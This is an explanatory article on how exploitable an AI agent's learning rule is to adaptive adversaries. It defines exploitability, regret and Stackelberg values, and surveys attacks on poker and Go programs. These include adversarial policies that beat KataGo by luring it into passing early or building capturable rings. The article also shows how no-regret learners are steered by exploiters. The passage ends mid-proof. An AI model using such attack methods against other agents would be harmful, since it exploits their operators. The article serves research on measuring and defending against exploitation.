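# Measuring how exploitable an AI agent's learning rule is by adaptive adversaries

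## Policies, learning rules and what exploitability measures

Many AI agents keep learning after release. A pricing program adjusts its prices based on recent sales, and an assistant built on a language model may keep notes from one conversation and use them in the next. Such agents often deal with the same counterpart repeatedly, which gives the counterpart time to work out how they learn. Suppose a wholesale buyer knows that a supplier's pricing program cuts its price after each week of poor sales. The buyer can stop ordering for a month to bring the price down, then stock up. Waiting would gain the buyer nothing if the supplier's prices were fixed.

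Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) study the general form of this situation in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*. Their opponent knows both sides' payoffs and the learner's exact update rule, and it can give up reward now to gain more later. Knowing the update rule lets this opponent help shape the learner's behaviour, which an ordinary opponent, however strong, takes as given.

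An agent's *policy* at a given moment is its rule for how to act in each situation. Its *learning rule* is the procedure by which it changes its policy in response to experience, whether by changing a network's weights, stored notes or the text in a model's context. The agent under test is the *learner*. The *exploiter* is an opponent that chooses its whole course of play to gain from the learner (papers also call it the optimizer, leader, shaper or adversary). The two interact over a *lifetime*, which *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines as a sequence of matches between which the learner's policy does not reset.

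### Payoffs, equilibria and commitment

In the simplest games, two players each pick an action without seeing the other's choice, and the two actions determine each player's payoff. In a repeated game, the same players do this for T rounds. Work on exploiting learners often uses two of these games. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the matcher wins if the sides agree while the other player wins if they differ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player cooperates or defects. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, but each player gets less when both defect than when both cooperate.

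| Game | Outcome | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies (first player is the matcher) | Same side | +1 | −1 |
| | Different sides | −1 | +1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| | First defects, second cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| | First cooperates, second defects | 0 | 5 |
| | Both defect | 1 | 1 |

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. The Prisoner's Dilemma is general-sum, meaning that the players' total payoff can vary, here from 2 to 6. The payoffs here come from Lee and colleagues. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) gives a lone defector 4 instead of 5, so raw scores from the two papers are not directly comparable.

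A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent. If the opponent in matching pennies shows heads at random in 60% of rounds, the matcher's best response is to show heads every time, which earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per round. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can profit by deviating alone. At equilibrium in matching pennies, both players toss a fair coin and average zero. At equilibrium in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both defect and earn 1.

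Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives a player the same payoff, the game value, and a player who uses an equilibrium strategy can count on at least that much on average against anyone. General-sum games have no such number, as *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) points out. Chicken shows why. Two drivers head for each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In the version that Garcia Segura and colleagues use, two swervers earn 2 each, a driver who goes straight past a swerver earns 3 and leaves the swerver 1, and a crash costs both 5. One driver going straight while the other swerves is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse, so a driver's equilibrium payoff can be 3 or 1. (A third equilibrium, in which both go straight one time in seven, pays about 1.86.)

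The usual substitute is the Stackelberg value, which is the most a player can earn by announcing a strategy, possibly a randomised one, and sticking to it while the other player best responds. In Chicken, if one driver credibly announces "straight", the other gets 1 by swerving and −5 by going straight, so the other swerves and the announcer gets 3. Announcing a strategy gives no advantage in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, because the other player defects whatever the announcement, and the Stackelberg value is 1. It gives no advantage in zero-sum games either. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) notes that the Stackelberg and Nash outcomes coincide there. In general-sum games, the Stackelberg value is at least as high as the announcer's payoff in any Nash equilibrium, and often higher.

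### From the exploitability of a policy to that of a learning rule

For a fixed policy in a zero-sum game, exploitability is the gap between the game value and what the policy earns against its worst opponent. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write it in the form

$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\sigma} v(\pi, \sigma),$$

where $v^*$ is the game value and $v(\pi,\sigma)$ is the payoff of policy $\pi$ against opponent $\sigma$. In matching pennies a fair coin scores 0, a coin that shows heads 60% of the time scores 0.2, and "always heads" scores 1, the maximum.

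The definition is practical because once one side's policy stops changing, the other side faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so a researcher can train a best response with standard reinforcement learning. However, exploitability measures how much an opponent can win, not how hard the winning play is to find. In a chess example from Timbers and colleagues, a strong program that loses to one particularly clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns.

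Now let the policy change. A learning rule takes everything that has happened so far and returns the policy for the next round. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis write it as exactly such a function, with the round number and the full sequence of past payoffs as its inputs. Seen this way, a learning rule is itself a policy, one whose "situation" is the whole history, and the lifetime is a single long game. The old definition then carries over. The exploitability of a learning rule $L$ over T rounds is

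$$\mathrm{Expl}_T(L) = \max_{\sigma}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_E(x_t, y_t)\right] - V_{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the exploiter's action in round t under its strategy $\sigma$, $y_t$ is the learner's action under $L$, $u_E$ is the exploiter's payoff, and $V_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference value, the payoff that counts as no exploitation. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measures adaptive programs this way. It treats a match of 1,000 rounds as one episode and uses zero as the reference value, but it reports the best response's total payoff over the match, whereas the formula above uses an average.

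The number of opponents to consider grows rapidly with the number of rounds. In one round of matching pennies, an exploiter has two possible actions. Over ten rounds, against a learner whose replies it can calculate in advance, it has 1,024 possible sequences. If the learner randomises, the exploiter may want to react to what the learner actually did. It then has up to 1,023 decision points, and the number of complete plans has 308 digits. Nobody can list all the candidates for a lifetime of realistic length, so researchers search for a strong exploiter or train one. Apart from sampling error, the exploitability they measure is a lower bound, because an opponent they did not find may do better.

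### A rule that loses every round while its average looks perfect

A learner can be exploitable even if its learning leads to an unexploitable policy. "Follow the leader", for example, is a simple rule that adds up what each action would have earned in all past rounds and plays the action with the highest total. Suppose a learner using this rule is the matcher in matching pennies and plays heads when the totals are tied. An exploiter who knows all this can compute the learner's next move and win by showing the opposite side.

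| Round | Score of heads before the round | Score of tails before the round | Learner plays | Exploiter plays | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Heads | Tails | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | Tails | Heads | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | Heads | Tails | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | Tails | Heads | −1 |

The pattern repeats forever. The learner loses every round, so the exploitability of the rule is 1, as bad as "always heads". Yet after any even number of rounds, its average play is half heads, which is the equilibrium mix and has an exploitability of zero. After an odd number of rounds t, the exploitability of the average is 1/t, which is below 0.01 by round 101.

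*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives the same example with payoffs of 0 and 1, in which the rule earns nothing while either fixed action would have won about half the rounds. The rule fails because it is predictable, and *Conditional Universal Consistency* (Fudenberg and Levine) observes that an opponent who predicts the next action can defeat any deterministic procedure. Tossing a coin whenever the scores were level would help the learner only a little. The exploiter would break even in those rounds and still win all the others, for an average of 0.5 per round.

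This matters because much of the theory about learning in games concerns averages. Follow the leader is the one-player version of fictitious play, in which each player best responds to the other's average play so far. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) restates Robinson's 1951 theorem that when both players of a zero-sum game use fictitious play, the exploitability of their average strategies goes to zero. This guarantee is useful to someone who wants to compute an equilibrium, stop, and release a frozen policy that draws its moves from the average. It gives no protection to someone who releases the rule while it is still running, because it applies only to the average policy, which the learner never actually plays.

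The gap can arise even without a malicious opponent. *From Weak Learning to Strong Learning in Fictitious Play Type Algorithms* (Swenson, Kar and Xavier, 2015) describes a game, due to Young, in which two players both want to choose the same action and both use fictitious play. If their actions differ in the first round, they differ in every later round. Their average play converges to an equilibrium, but both earn the lowest possible payoff in every round.

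### Choosing the reference value

In a zero-sum game, there is little dispute that the reference value should be the game value. An exploiter could secure that much against any opponent, so only the excess counts as exploitation. In general-sum games, the choice of reference value is unsettled, and it can change whether an agent is judged exploitable.

The Stackelberg value is the most common choice in theoretical work. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) explains why. Under mild conditions, an opponent can get about that much per round from any learner with low regret (defined below) by repeating its Stackelberg strategy. Any earnings beyond that come from varying its play to influence what the learner learns. Hartline calls a learning algorithm *manipulable* if, in some game, some strategy earns more than the Stackelberg value by a margin that does not vanish as the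 rounds accumulate.

Lee and colleagues instead subtract what a named strategy earns against the same learning rule. In matching pennies, that strategy is to flip a fair coin, which averages zero against any opponent, so the reference equals the game value. In their other games, it is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Its payoff depends on the learner, so the reference varies between learners.

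Suppose an exploiter averages 3.5 per round against a learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and tit-for-tat would have averaged 3 against the same learner. The exploitability is 2.5 relative to the Stackelberg value of 1, but 0.5 relative to tit-for-tat's average. Both figures are correct, so comparing exploitability scores across papers requires checking which reference each paper uses.

Exploitability measured against the Stackelberg value can be negative. If an agent in Chicken goes straight no matter what happens, its opponent can do no better than swerve and earn 1. The Stackelberg value is 3, so the agent's exploitability is 1 − 3 = −2. In effect, the agent has taken the Stackelberg leader's role by committing to an action, and it exploits others. The Stackelberg value is therefore a sensible zero point for learners that eventually respond to incentives, but a strange one for agents that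 do not.

### Gain, loss and influence

The definition measures the exploiter's gain, but people responsible for a learner usually care about the learner's loss. The two are equal in zero-sum games, and Lee and colleagues note that this holds for matching pennies but not for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

An exploiter's gain can be much larger than the learner's loss. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained pairs of agents built on a small language model to play repeated games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two *naive learners*, which each treated the other as a fixed part of the environment, ended up defecting and earned 1.00 per round each. When the researchers replaced one of them with an agent trained to influence how its partner learned, that agent earned 3.96 per round and the remaining naive learner earned 0.10. Compared with the earlier result, the exploiter gained 2.96 and the learner lost 0.90.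 Most of the gain did not come from the learner's earlier payoff, because mutual defection had kept both agents' payoffs low.

*Opponent shaping* means choosing one's own behaviour for its effect on what another agent learns, and it need not harm anyone. The same researchers tested it in the Stag Hunt, where two players who both hunt stag earn 4 each, two who both hunt hare earn 1 each, and a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing while the hare hunter gets 3. Pairs of naive learners mostly settled on hare and averaged 1.30 each. With a shaping agent in the pair, both players averaged 3.96.

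The shaper and the learner each gained 2.66 per round over the naive pair's 1.30. With 1.30 as the reference value, the shaper's gain could look like severe exploitation if the learner's payoff were ignored. Measured from the Stackelberg value, the shaper gained nothing, because a player who announces "stag" can expect 4, slightly more than the shaper got. Influence by itself is therefore poor evidence of exploitation, and in general-sum games it is safer to report both players' payoffs than a single score.

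The distinction between the opponent's gain and the learner's loss also affects which opponent counts as the worst. Lanctot and colleagues describe a "nemesis" that only tries to minimise the agent's return. In rock-paper-scissors, this is also the opponent that earns the most, but in Chicken the two differ. A selfish driver wants the learner to swerve, which leaves the learner with 1, while a spiteful driver wants a crash, in which both lose 5. The definition above covers only the selfish driver.

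### Regret and swap regret

A different tradition judges learners with no mention of a best-responding opponent. It takes the opponent's moves as they came and asks how much better the learner could have done against them. *Regret* is how much more the learner would have earned with the single best fixed action in hindsight. If $u(b, x_t)$ is the learner's payoff from action $b$ against the opponent's move $x_t$, and $b_t$ is what the learner actually played, then

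$$\mathrm{Regret}_T = \max_{b} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(b, x_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(b_t, x_t).$$

*Swap regret* allows a finer correction. For each action, it looks at the rounds in which the learner played that action and asks what the best substitute in those rounds would have earned:

$$\mathrm{SwapRegret}_T = \max_{f} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u(f(b_t), x_t) - u(b_t, x_t) \right],$$

where $f$ assigns a substitute to every action (possibly the action itself). Swap regret is never smaller than regret, since replacing everything with one fixed action is among the permitted swaps. A learner is *no-regret* if its expected regret grows more slowly than T whatever the opponent does, so that regret per round shrinks towards zero, and *no-swap-regret* if the same holds for swap regret.

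Follow the leader has high regret and high swap regret in the matching pennies example. Over an even number of rounds T, it earns −T. Always playing heads would have earned zero, because the exploiter showed each side half the time, so regret is 1 per round. The exploiter always showed the opposite side from the learner, so the learner would have won every round by swapping its heads and tails, which makes swap regret 2 per round.

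Both measures hold the opponent's moves constant. A learner that always cooperates against tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns 3 per round. Defecting against the same cooperative moves would have earned it 5, so its regret is 2 per round. A learner that always defects against tit-for-tat earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, yet it has no regret. These regret figures leave out how tit-for-tat would have responded to different play. An exploiter chooses its moves with the learner's replies in mind, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis stress that a low-regret guarantee leaves largely open how much the exploiter can earn by doing so.

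## Finding the worst opponent of game-playing programs: poker and Go

Most of the tools for measuring exploitability come from research on poker programs. These programs usually try to approximate an equilibrium, so the amount a perfect opponent could win from them directly measures how far they fall short. They also have fixed policies, which makes that opponent much easier to find.

### Exact calculation in poker and its limits

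A computer can calculate a best response to a fixed policy by working backwards from the end of the game. In poker, the responder cannot see the program's cards, so it has to choose one action for all the hands the program might hold, using the program's policy to work out how likely each hand is. Suppose the program gets a strong or a weak hand equally often, always bets the strong one and bets the weak one half the time. After a bet, its hand is strong two times in three. If the responder loses 1 by folding, loses 2 by calling against a strong hand and wins 2 by calling against a weak one, then calling loses 0.67 on average and is the better choice. If the program bet only a tenth of its weak hands, calling would lose about 1.64 on average and the responder should fold. The computer solves all the final decisions this way, uses their values to solve the decisions before them, and continues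 back to the start of the game, where it gets the exact amount that the best response wins on average.

Calculating a best response exactly normally takes a full pass through the game tree, which contains every possible sequence of cards and actions. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) described a method that can often avoid the full pass and that suits parallel computing. It made exact calculation feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed and there are roughly 10<sup>14</sup> decision points. A computer processing a billion decision points per second would finish in a little over a day. However, no speed-up of this kind will help with the no-limit version, which has around 10<sup>160</sup> decision points, or with Go, which has about 10<sup>170</sup>.

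*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) proposed local best response as a substitute for computing the exact best response. It tracks the exact probability of each hand the program could hold but looks only a short way ahead. Beyond that, it uses a rule of thumb, typically that both players will check or call until the hand ends.

Lisý and Bowling used this crude opponent to test leading programs, including the second- and third-best performers in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. They found that all of the programs were substantially more exploitable than a player who folds every hand. Such a player loses only the forced opening bets, an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Programs that simplified the game by treating similar hands as identical lost over 3 big blinds per hand.

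The results of local best response depend heavily on how the researcher sets it up. Against Slumbot, a strong no-limit program, it won 0.76 big blinds per hand when it could choose among 56 bets throughout, but 3.76 when it had to check or call for the first two betting rounds. A true best response can never do better with fewer options, so the first figure greatly understates Slumbot's weakness.

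### Training an opponent instead of calculating one

Timbers and colleagues wanted a method that did not need a poker player's rules of thumb. Theirs is called ISMCTS-BR, after information set Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that explores a game with hidden information by simulating many possible continuations. It works as follows:

1. The researchers freeze the agent under test.
2. When the opponent has to move, it works out the exact odds on whatever is hidden, using the agent's policy, and draws one possibility from them.
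3. It simulates play from there. It chooses its own moves by balancing the promising against the little-tried, and queries the agent's policy for the replies. When a simulation reaches a new position, a neural network estimates the final result.
4. After many simulations, it chooses a move based on how often the search tried each one.
5. The network then trains on the finished games, learning to predict both the moves the search preferred and the final results, so later searches start from better guesses.

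The estimate of exploitability is the opponent's average winnings at the end of training. In a game like Go, where no information is hidden, the second step is unnecessary.

A trained opponent might win much less than the maximum possible, so Timbers and colleagues first tested ISMCTS-BR in cases where they knew that maximum or could bound it. Against an agent that moved at random, it got at least 90% of the achievable winnings in every game they tried. It got between 94.9% and 99.9% in seven small games against rough approximations of an equilibrium. The weakest result was 77%, against a no-limit poker player that always raises, but this may be an underestimate because the researchers had to use an upper bound in place of the exact value.

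Comparisons with local best response were mixed. Against a random player in limit poker, the trained opponent found 90% of the exact exploitability and local best response found 65%. Against a player that always calls, local best response was slightly ahead because its rule of thumb was exactly right for that player. Against a reproduction of Slumbot, the trained opponent won 1.26 big blinds per hand. Local best response with no special restrictions had won less than that from the original Slumbot, but its best hand-tuned version had won 4.02, more than three times as much. The method used to train the opponent is general enough for many more games, but it won't necessarily beat a technique that experts designed for a particular game.

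Training an opponent also shows how long it takes to learn to beat a policy, which the exact exploitability doesn't measure. In Leduc poker, a very small poker game, always folding has an exploitability of 1, and the policy from an equilibrium-seeking algorithm stopped after seven steps has one of 1.01, but ISMCTS-BR took longer to learn to beat the second policy.

The researchers then tested Go agents trained with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning board games through self-play. They trained two versions of the agent. The stronger version won about 77% of the games between them, but it lost roughly 40% of its games against an opponent trained to exploit it, while the weaker version lost 20% against its own trained opponent. Choosing between the two by their head-to-head results would therefore have meant picking the more exploitable agent.

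Those percentages depended as much on the attacker as on the agents. When the researchers trained the attacker in stages, against an agent that at first ran one simulation per move and eventually ran 800, the attacker's win rate rose to around 90%. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, read the same curves as a 90% win rate against an agent with no search and 65% against one running 800 simulations. In either reading, changing the attacker's training schedule made the agents appear much more exploitable.

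### The attacks on KataGo

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their attackers started from random play and could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Like Timbers and colleagues, they trained against progressively harder versions of the program. They also tracked how much compute they used, because beating KataGo by training a stronger Go player for longer would have shown very little.

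The first successful attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

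So they ran the attack again on the patched program and found a much more serious weakness: the new attacker could lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The win rates below depend on the number of *visits*, which measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

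| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search (patched against early passing) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits (patched) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits (unpatched) | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. Yet human amateurs could beat the attacker, so its wins over KataGo did not come from playing good Go. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the attacker's strategy from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer assistance.

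### Attempts at a defence

These results are from 2022. KataGo's developer responded that December by starting a small share of KataGo's training games from ring positions, and by May 2023 the original attacker could hardly win a game. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks, and its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits using a slightly different version of the same trick.

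Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by testing three defences. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which by then had continued for more than twice as long. The second was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and training the victim to resist it. The third was a new program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's, in case the weakness came from the network design. They trained new attackers against each finished program.

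| Defended program | Attacker | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New trick, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
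| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences held. The attacker that tricked KataGo into giving away two stones for no reason took 6% as much computing to train as its victim. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row took less than 5%. To a human, the various ring attacks look much alike and are about equally easy to stop, but the programs did not generalise from one to another. The vision transformer result also makes it unlikely that KataGo's type of network caused the weakness, though Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

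The defences did increase the computing needed for an attack, and defending against any one fixed attacker took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, if someone can find a way to generate them with less computing.

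Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, had already tried variety in two simple games. They trained agents against a population of opponents, then trained new attackers against those agents. In Laser Tag, where two players chase and tag each other on a grid, attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat agents that had trained by self-play for 25 million. Attackers took longer to beat agents trained against populations of 20 to 80, and larger populations generally helped more, though the results were noisy. In the other game, Simple Push, there was no significant gain from having more than two opponents. Training with *n* opponents takes *n* + 1 times as much computing as self-play. The method delayed attackers in these two small games, but this doesn't show that it would protect a Go program.

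### What a trained opponent proves

The amount by which a trained opponent's winnings exceed a reference value is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. In Go, if the players alternate colours and a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the game value is zero, and a copy of the agent would also break even against it. An attacker that wins 72% of its games therefore shows an exploitability of at least 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44.

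By the same arithmetic, a 42% win rate doesn't demonstrate any exploitability, since the copy would win more often. The 20% and 40% results against AlphaZero have the same problem. The 42% result against the nine-round program is still alarming because a weak, bizarre style of play should win almost no games against a program that strong.

A failed search for a winning attacker is much harder to interpret, because it shows only that a particular attacker, with a particular amount of training, did not find a way to win. KataGo's patched version won all 1,000 games against the early-passing attacker, then lost all 1,048 to the next one. The separately trained attacker that beat the nine-round program at 512 visits levelled off at a 4% win rate when the program had 4,096 visits. A tester with only that attacker might have concluded that a moderate amount of search made the program safe, but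 the last attacker in the series won 42% of its games against the same program at 65,536 visits.

### When the program itself changes

All of these attackers trained against a fixed program. KataGo changed between 2022 and 2024, but each attacker targeted one frozen version, and none chose its early play to influence what later versions would learn. One possible defence that Tseng and colleagues mention is to update the victim while attackers are still looking for an exploit. The victim would then be a learner, and testing frozen copies of it would no longer be enough to measure how exploitable it is.

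In *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games*, Šustr, Schmid and colleagues (2020) use a game they call coordinated matching pennies to show what can go wrong. The first player secretly picks heads or tails. A public coin flip then comes up left or right. After seeing the flip, the second player also picks heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. The flip doesn't affect the payoffs, so the second player is safe with any strategy that plays heads half the time overall.

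| Second player's strategy | Chance of heads after left | Chance of heads after right | Heads overall | Best response earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Equilibrium B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Equilibrium C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A after left, C after right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A after left, B after right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Now suppose the second player is a program that solves the game again before each move. The solver always returns a correct equilibrium, but it happens to return A when the flip is left and B when it is right. Every move the program makes comes from an equilibrium, but it always plays heads, so an opponent who notices this wins every match.

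In *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, Schmid (2021) gives this as a general warning about online algorithms, which work out what to do only in the situations they reach. Schmid's first example has no hidden information. A player chooses left or right, and a later choice is between X and Y. Suppose, for illustration, that right ends the game with a payoff of 1, while left leads to the later choice, where Y gives 1 and X gives 0. "Left, then Y" is optimal. So is "right, with X planned for later", because the player never reaches the later choice and the bad plan doesn't affect the payoff. A program that takes its first move from one solution and its second from the other can go left, play X and get 0. In games without hidden information, this can be fixed by using only solutions that are also optimal in positions they never reach. Coordinated matching pennies shows that this fix fails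 once information is hidden.

These programs lack *soundness*. An online algorithm is ε-sound if, against any opponent and over any number of matches, its expected average payoff is at least that of a fixed strategy within ε of equilibrium. In the terms used earlier, its lifetime exploitability is at most ε. Checking this exactly is rarely practical because the number of possible opponents grows so quickly with the number of matches.

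One shortcut is to query the program in each situation, record its answers in a table and compute the table's exploitability. Šustr and colleagues built a toy program to show why this can mislead. It plays heads in whichever situation it meets first and tails in the other, then sticks to those answers. The table is a perfect equilibrium regardless of the order of the queries. But the program always plays heads in its first match, so an opponent can guarantee a win in that match. After that, the program's play is an equilibrium and the opponent can only break even. Its exploitability per match is therefore 1 over a lifetime of one match and 0.01 over a lifetime of a hundred.

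The problem also affects Online Outcome Sampling, an algorithm that researchers had actually used. It improves its strategy during play, focusing on the current situation, and its inventors had presented it as converging to equilibrium. Šustr and colleagues imitated its behaviour in coordinated matching pennies, with starting values chosen to make the separate solutions differ. Each solution had an exploitability of about 0.001, but the strategy the algorithm would play had an exploitability of 0.17, even after a million computation steps.

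DeepStack and Libratus, two programs that beat professional poker players, safely recompute their strategies during play by keeping all their decisions consistent with a single equilibrium. A program that is supposed to adapt to its opponents can't do this, but Šustr and colleagues show that it can be sound if its regret is low enough. In a zero-sum game, if a learner's regret per match shrinks towards zero, so does the most that any opponent can win from it per match beyond the game value.

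## How a learner with no regret can still be exploited

In a zero-sum game, low regret limits what an opponent can win, because the opponent's winnings are the learner's losses. In general-sum games the two need not match, and an exploiter can gain a lot while the learner's regret stays at zero. Deng and colleagues show this with a small game.

### A game with three learner actions

The exploiter picks a row and the learner picks a column. In each cell, the exploiter's payoff comes first.

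| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.05 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The exploiter aims to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which gives it a payoff of 2. But a learner that expects Bottom will choose Mid, and the exploiter then loses 2.

Announcing a strategy doesn't solve this problem. If the exploiter commits to playing Bottom with probability q, the learner's expected payoff is 0.05 − 1.05q from Left, 2q − 1 from Mid and 0 from Right.

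| Chance of Bottom | Learner's best reply | Exploiter earns |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.048 | Left | 0 |
| Between 0.048 and 0.5 | Right | 4q − 2, which is below 0 |
| Exactly 0.5 | Right (tied with Mid) | 0 |
| Above 0.5 | Mid | −2 |

The Stackelberg value is therefore 0. The exploiter can get it by always playing Top, or by mixing its two actions equally if the learner breaks the tie in the exploiter's favour.

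Suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the learner always chooses the action that would have given it the highest total payoff so far. The exploiter plays Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times.

| After round | Total for Left | Total for Mid | Total for Right | Learner's next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 525 | 0 | −475 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −475 | 0 | 0 | (end) |

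During the first half, the learner plays Left, which builds a small lead over Right. The exploiter then switches to Bottom, which erases that lead in 25 rounds. The learner moves to Right and stays there because Mid is still far behind from the first half. The exploiter earns nothing in the first 525 rounds and 2 in each of the remaining 475, for a total of 950, or 0.95 per round.

The learner gains 25, loses 25 and then earns nothing, so it finishes on zero. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned zero, so its regret is zero. Its swap regret is 475, because Mid would have earned it 1 in every round it played Right. Yet the learner's earnings look unremarkable, because it would also have averaged zero if the exploiter had used the half-and-half Stackelberg mix.

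### Which algorithms are vulnerable

The learner in this example uses follow the leader, which is easy to beat anyway, but the same attack works against a large class of algorithms with good regret guarantees, which Deng and colleagues call *mean-based*. An algorithm is γ-mean-based if it plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total is more than γT behind another's. It is mean-based if γ can shrink to zero as the number of rounds T grows. With γ = 0.0025 and 1,000 rounds, an action more than 2.5 points behind has a probability of at most 1 in 400 of being played in a given round.

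Several standard algorithms qualify. Multiplicative weights (also called Hedge or exponential weights) gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with its total payoff so far. Follow the perturbed leader adds random bonuses to these totals and picks the action with the highest result. EXP3 is for learners that see only the payoff of the action they chose. The exploiter can use the same fixed sequence of moves against any of these algorithms, so it does not need to know which one it faces.

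The result applies to long runs, and real algorithms are harder to exploit over short ones. With the step size that Hartline gives for 1,000 rounds, exponential weights still plays Right about 40% of the time at round 500, and the exploiter loses 2 each time it does. By direct calculation, the two-phase plan earns about 0.24 per round over 1,000 rounds, and about 0.77 over 100,000 with the step size adjusted to match. Both are well above the Stackelberg value of zero.

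Deng and colleagues treat exploitation as a steering problem. A mean-based learner's behaviour depends almost entirely on the gaps between its totals, so its state in this game can be described by a pair of numbers, Left's lead over Right and Mid's lead over Right. The exploiter's plan moves that state from (0, 0) to (25, −500), then to (0, −475) and finally to (−475, 0), where Mid is about to catch up. Any plan is a path of this kind, but *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* notes that the steering formulation does not provide an efficient general method for finding the best path.

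### What low regret does guarantee

An exploiter who repeats a Stackelberg strategy earns about the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. Deng and colleagues prove this lower bound by adjusting the strategy slightly, so that the reply the exploiter wants is strictly best for the learner. In the three-action game, the exploiter could play Bottom 49% of the time. Right then earns the learner 0.02 more per round than Mid, and the exploiter earns −0.04 when the learner plays Right. A learner whose total regret is 20 can choose another action in at most about 1,000 rounds, however long the game lasts. The proof assumes that the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some mix of the others always equals or beats.

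The exploiter also has to know the learner's payoffs. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that a learner can act as if it had different payoffs by responding badly whenever the exploiter tries its Stackelberg strategy and otherwise following an ordinary no-swap-regret algorithm. The learner can keep its swap regret low while doing this, and an exploiter that is still working out the learner's payoffs may abandon its best strategy.

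Low regret also stops the exploiter from getting more than the Stackelberg value in the long run in zero-sum games, for the reason given above, and in games where the learner has only two actions. With two actions, only three swaps change anything: always play the first action, always play the second, or exchange the two. The gain from exchanging them equals the sum of the gains from the other two swaps, so if both of those are small, it is small too. Low regret then implies low swap regret, so the attack can work only if the learner has at least three actions.

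### Why low swap regret limits the exploiter

A no-swap-regret learner limits the exploiter to about the Stackelberg value, regardless of the number of actions. Hartline's version of the proof sorts the rounds by what the learner played.

1. Take all the rounds in which the learner played some action b, and average the exploiter's moves over them to get a mixed strategy.
2. If no substitute for b would have done better in those rounds, b was a best response to that mix. The exploiter could then have earned the same average by announcing the mix in advance, so it earned at most the Stackelberg value V.
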